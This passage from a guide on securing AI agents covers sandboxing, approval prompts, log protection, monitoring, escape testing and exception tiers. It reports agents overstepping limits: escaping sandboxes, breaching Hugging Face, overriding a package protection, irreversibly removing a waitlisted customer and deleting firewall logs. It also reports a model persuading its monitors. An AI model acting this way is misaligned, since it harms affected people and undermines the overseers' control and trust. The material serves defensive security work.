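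Destroying the sandbox after each issue is a useful addition, because a prompt injection then cannot leave a program there for the next one. The company also has to discard or separate caches, since OpenAI's agents found notes, keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage. This makes jobs slower, because each one has to fetch its packages again or start from an image that already contains them.

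### Destructive actions and approval

An agent can do damage with permissions that its user would consider ordinary. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (August 2026) described an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved the method, and a prompt could have forbidden it only if somebody had foreseen it. The booking system, however, could have blocked one customer's assistant from changing another customer's place.

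The best way to limit an agent's destructive actions is to withhold the permissions they require. The triage agent, for example, never needs to delete anything. Where an agent does need to delete data, the system that holds the data can keep a copy for some weeks so that a mistaken deletion can be undone.

Human approval is the usual safeguard for whatever remains. The Australian Signals Directorate wants it for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, and says designers or operators should decide which actions need it. An agent that decides for itself when to ask could fail to ask about the actions that most need approval.

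People stop reading approval prompts if there are too many. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful. On average, the developer will approve harmless requests for 100 working days before a harmful one arrives, and by then will probably be approving them without reading. Even specialists can become too quick to dismiss warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

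A company can reduce the number of approval prompts by asking only about actions the agent cannot undo and allowing the rest within the sandbox. Another option is the auto-review mode in OpenAI's Codex, where a second model examines each action that requires elevated permissions, then asks the user or blocks the action if it looks risky. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident.

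That is a good result for a filter, but some dangerous actions would still get through without anyone seeing them. A reviewing model can also accept the same bad argument as the agent, as some of Anthropic's monitors did with the attack by Mythos 5. Auto-review is therefore more useful for reducing how many questions a person has to answer than for deciding whether to allow an irreversible action.

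### Logs and monitoring

If an agent can edit its own logs, an investigator can't trust them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent with broad write access that installs security updates. Someone asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The guidance recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

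The logs should cover network connections as well as tool calls, because a program the agent starts may open its own connections. The logs are of little use unless somebody acts on them. Johnson reports that researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have happened over the summer, which raised questions about how well anyone was monitoring the agents.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to depend almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because of the volume of data. The US guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI. For the triage agent, simple rules can do much of the monitoring, because any connection to an unfamiliar address is suspicious.

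Staff also have to act on alerts. In June, OpenAI's staff received one but let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a serious alert from the reasoning monitor are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Staff now have to justify continuing, so there will be some needless interruptions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

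### Testing effective access

The last item is a test of all the others. A review of settings shows the intended access, but the effective access can differ, for example because a network policy has no plugin to enforce it. The team should run a harmless program with the agent's identity, on the same kind of machine and with the same settings. The program should be able to read an issue and propose a comment, but its attempts to reach the metadata service, the cluster's API, another repository and an unapproved website should all fail. Asking the agent what it can reach is no substitute, because its answer may be incomplete or wrong.

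According to Kubernetes, Agent Sandbox has an automated test that creates 17 kinds of unsafe sandbox and checks that its strict policy rejects each one. This is a good model for testing the policy, but it does not test what a process can reach from inside an approved sandbox.

A capable agent may also find routes that nobody thought to put in a checklist, so Anthropic has the model try to escape. It asks testers to do this at length because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. If a model fails to escape in 30 independent attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its escape rate is below about 10%. After 3,000 failed attempts, that limit falls to about 0.1%, or one escape in 1,000 runs.

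Such tests can themselves cause harm, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI to attack the controls only where an action outside the test could not harm critical systems. They also recommend outside auditors. According to Johnson, critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security companies. But OpenAI also engaged CrowdStrike, a large security company, to validate its main findings about the July incident. The company with the triage agent probably doesn't need an outside auditor, but somebody other than the agent's developer should run the checks and repeat them whenever the cluster, the identity's permissions or the agent's tools change.

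### When a restriction blocks the task

Any restriction may lead an agent to look for a way around it. In a mild example from the Collabnix workshop, the reader asks an agent to install a Python package, and the installation fails because of a protection against changing the system's own packages. The agent overrides the protection and installs the package. This did no harm in a disposable virtual machine, but OpenAI's agents also began with missing files and failed connections.

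The company can reduce the problem by giving agents tasks they can complete, though checking this takes effort. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix for faults including broken tasks, misconfigurations and rewards that a model could cheat. Anthropic is well resourced and still let these faults accumulate, so an ordinary company should expect some of its agents' tasks to be impossible too.

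The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in Irregular's tests lacked. The triage agent could have a third tool that marks an issue as needing a human, and its instructions could define using that tool as success. A refused request should come with a clear message that the restriction is deliberate, because an agent that mistakes it for a fault may try to fix it.

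The system can then end the job if refusals continue. Anthropic's monitor for its internal cyber evaluations blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. How many refusals to allow depends on the work. The triage agent has no legitimate reason to contact an unknown address, so the system can end its job after one attempt. A coding agent will have harmless actions refused every day, and if the first refusal ended its work, developers would turn the restrictions off.

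### Tiers and exceptions

Most of the disagreement about strictness is easier to settle if riskier work starts with stricter defaults. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* describes two levels of isolation on the platform METR uses for evaluations. The strict level blocks internet access except to listed domains, and METR requires it for cyber evaluations. Other work starts at the standard level unless the operator makes the strict level the default. OpenAI's plan similarly separates high-risk workloads from the rest.

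The sources still differ on which agents belong in the stricter tier. The Australian Signals Directorate would avoid the question for most organisations by keeping agents away from sensitive tasks. That is safe advice, but companies already use agents on private code and production systems. The NCSC seems closer to current practice, because it accepts higher-risk deployments and asks for more controls. A sensible rule is to start an agent in the stricter tier if it runs code, reads text from strangers or can reach private data, and to let its team argue for the less strict one. Under this rule, most coding agents would start in the stricter tier.

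Some agents will need exceptions, and exceptions tend to last, as internet access did in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests. If an exception has an expiry date, somebody has to review it before it can continue. A company that grants 20 exceptions a year and never withdraws any has 60 after three years. If each expires after 90 days, it has about five at any time. If teams renew half of them at each expiry, the number settles at around ten.

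Automatic expiry will sometimes break a working agent, so the owner should get a warning beforehand and a quick way to renew. Renewal should require a current reason and a fresh access test, or it will become another prompt that people approve without reading. Each exception should cover only what is needed, such as one domain for one agent. When the triage agent's developer asks for read access to the company's other repositories, the reviewer can grant it for a month on condition that the agent's comments go only to employees during that time.
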